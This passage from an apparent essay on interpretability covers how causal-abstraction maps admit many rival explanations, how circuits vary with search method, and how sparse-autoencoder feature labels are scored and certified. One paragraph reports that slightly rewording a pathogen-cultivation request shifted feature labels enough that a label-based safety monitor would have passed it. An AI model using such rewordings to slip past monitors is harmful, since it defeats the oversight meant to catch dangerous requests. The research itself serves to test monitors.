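- They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for nodes that could hold the intermediate values. Both algorithms reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 such mappings in total.

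As the hidden layers grew from two nodes to five, the median number of explanations in the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. In the second search, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping.

The counts probably overstate the disagreement, since two circuits that differ by one redundant connection count separately. XOR is also an easy test to pass because it has only four inputs, which give 16 pairs of base and source, ignoring added noise. Training a network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. But more testing on XOR would not have solved the problem, because rival algorithms can score perfectly on all 16 pairs.

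A third adding network, Z, shows how this can happen. Its three hidden nodes hold a + b + c, a and c, and its output copies node 1. In one explanation, Z computes a + b first and then adds c, with a + b mapped to node 1 minus node 3. For the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6), the intervention sets this difference to the source value, 9, and leaves node 3 at 3. Node 1 must then be 12, so the output is 12, as the explanation predicts. In a second explanation, Z computes b + c first and then adds a, with b + c mapped to node 1 minus node 2. The source value is now 11 and node 2 stays at 1, so the output is again 12, as predicted. Both explanations pass on every pair of inputs, but both are false of Z in any ordinary sense, because Z never adds two of the numbers first.

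Sutter and colleagues proved a much more general result. If a network does a task and meets a few technical assumptions, then for any algorithm that does the same task, there is a map under which the network matches it perfectly. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can still lead to any output.

Their experiments also included networks that can't do the task. One test uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and picks one accordingly. With a complex enough map, the algorithm scored 100% on language models whose weights were still random. These models had not learned the task, so the map, which was itself a neural network, must have done the missing computation. The test is the counterpart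 of a vacuous contract, since even an untrained network can pass it.

### Restricting the maps

One response is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones, on the hypothesis that networks store information linearly. With linear maps, the score on the names task came close to 100% only once the model had finished training, and it rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model with a causal variable in nonlinear form, although small networks do contain such representations. Too strict a rule would reject true explanations. Sutter and colleagues accept the restriction where there is reason to believe the hypothesis, but otherwise see no principled way to choose how complex a map may be.

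Linear maps can also be too permissive. Both false explanations of network Z used them. Allowing only rotations, a narrower class that several researchers prefer, would rule out both. A rotation that swapped in the source's a + b would move Z's output only half as far as it should, from 6 to 9. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports a similar danger in language models, where some linear maps combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable the researcher was looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps.

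Two easy controls help more than any fixed rule. Researchers can run the same search on an untrained network, where it should fail, and test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, a seemingly perfect map scored poorly. An explanation that fails either control deserves little trust, even if its original score was high.

Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it predicts what the network will do or helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and point out that physics has two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but predict the same results. The view is reasonable for someone who wants to adjust a network and can check the effect. It is less reassuring for an engineer who wants to remove the bank's guard because "the network works out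 the overdraft first", since rival explanations that agree on every tested input may differ on an untested one.

Recent work suggests that the problem occurs in pretrained language models, but to varying degrees. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of groups of neurons that supposedly produce an answer, in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

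Part of the instability comes from the search methods. Suppose two components can each produce the answer alone. Breaking either one changes nothing, so a method that breaks one component at a time finds neither. A method that starts from a broken run and repairs one component at a time finds both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that the pattern reverses when both components are necessary. Two researchers could therefore report different circuits for the same network without either making a mistake. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, which suggests that they were not just different views of one mechanism.

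### Labels for neurons and features

Most readers will see a label, such as "this neuron activates for dogs", and never a circuit. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly train a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. A language model then writes a label for a feature based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

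The usual way to score a label is by prediction. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), for example, a model writes a description from up to five of the most strongly activating samples. It then sees other samples, some that activate the feature and some random ones, and has to decide which match the description. The score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of matches that are right) and recall R (the share of activating samples found):

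F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a feature responds only to golden retrievers and the label is "dogs". If ten activating passages all mention dogs and ten random passages don't, precision and recall are both 1. If the ten random passages were about poodles instead, the judge would match the label to all 20, and precision would drop to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67. Random samples seldom include the near misses that would show a label is too broad, so a high score may be weak evidence of where the feature stops responding. Postconditions passed for the same reason when nobody had tested them against the natural mistakes.

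Testers can look for those near misses by intervening on the input. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) builds new inputs from the proposed concept and observes how the neuron's activation changes. A tester could write passages about poodles and see whether the feature responds. This checks what activates the feature, but readers often assume that a label also describes the feature's effects, for example that a feature labeled "dangerous request" makes the model refuse.

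Checking how a feature affects a model's output requires changing the feature and observing the result. Features with similar activating examples and similar direct effects on the next word can still influence the model differently. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a preliminary comparison from May 2026 in which a language model had to pick, from a group of such features, the one that would steer a given prompt. It did better when it also saw which later features each candidate connects to, but it still made many errors, and the researchers called the problem far from solved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the more general point that features describe activations in isolation, whereas behavior depends on how components interact.

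Labels can also change when the meaning of the input doesn't. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) slightly reworded a request about cultivating a pathogen, and the labels of the strongest features then suggested "workplace culture". A safety monitor that relied on the labels would have let the request through. They also searched for the rewordings that changed the 20 strongest features most. In the autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, roughly 17 of the 20 remained after one word was replaced with a synonym, and 14 remained after a complete rephrasing. For GPT-2, a much older model, about 11 remained after a synonym replacement and 5 after a complete rephrasing.

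A change in the description doesn't always mean the labels are wrong. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the one-word replacements, so an accurate description of its activations should sometimes change too.

### What a verifier can prove about the inside of a network

When KeY proves a loop invariant, the proof covers every permitted run, and the program defines what the variables in the invariant mean. Interchange interventions and label scores usually cover only a sample of inputs, and the meaning of their terms depends on a map or label that somebody chose. Neural network verifiers can cover every input, at least within small regions.

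Ladner and Althoff used one to measure how well an autoencoder stands in for a model. They collected the activations that synonyms could produce in a layer, enclosed them in a continuous region H, and tried to prove

for all h in H: ‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ,

where SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. This has the form of a contract, and a proof covers every point in the region. The smallest δ they could prove for GPT-2 was large in the later layers, and so was the largest gap they could find by attack, so the problem was not just a weak verifier. Training the autoencoder with the verifier in mind cut the provable gap in one layer by about 90%. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive every change in the region. The regions also have to be built separately for each layer, because the verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through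 the whole model.

A small δ means that the autoencoder's features add up to nearly the right activations. Swapping all the labels on those features wouldn't affect the proof, so it doesn't show that feature 4,012 represents pathogens.

Unlike most values inside a network, attention weights have a declared meaning. A transformer's design defines the weight that position 7 gives to position 3, so nobody has to train a map to find it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, state properties of these weights, such as which positions receive the most attention, and certify them for every input in a bounded neighborhood. The explanation "at this point it attends mainly to the customer's balance" could therefore be checked against something close to an invariant, for inputs near the one in question. Checking the further claim "because it is worried about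 an overdraft" would still require a map from worry to activations.
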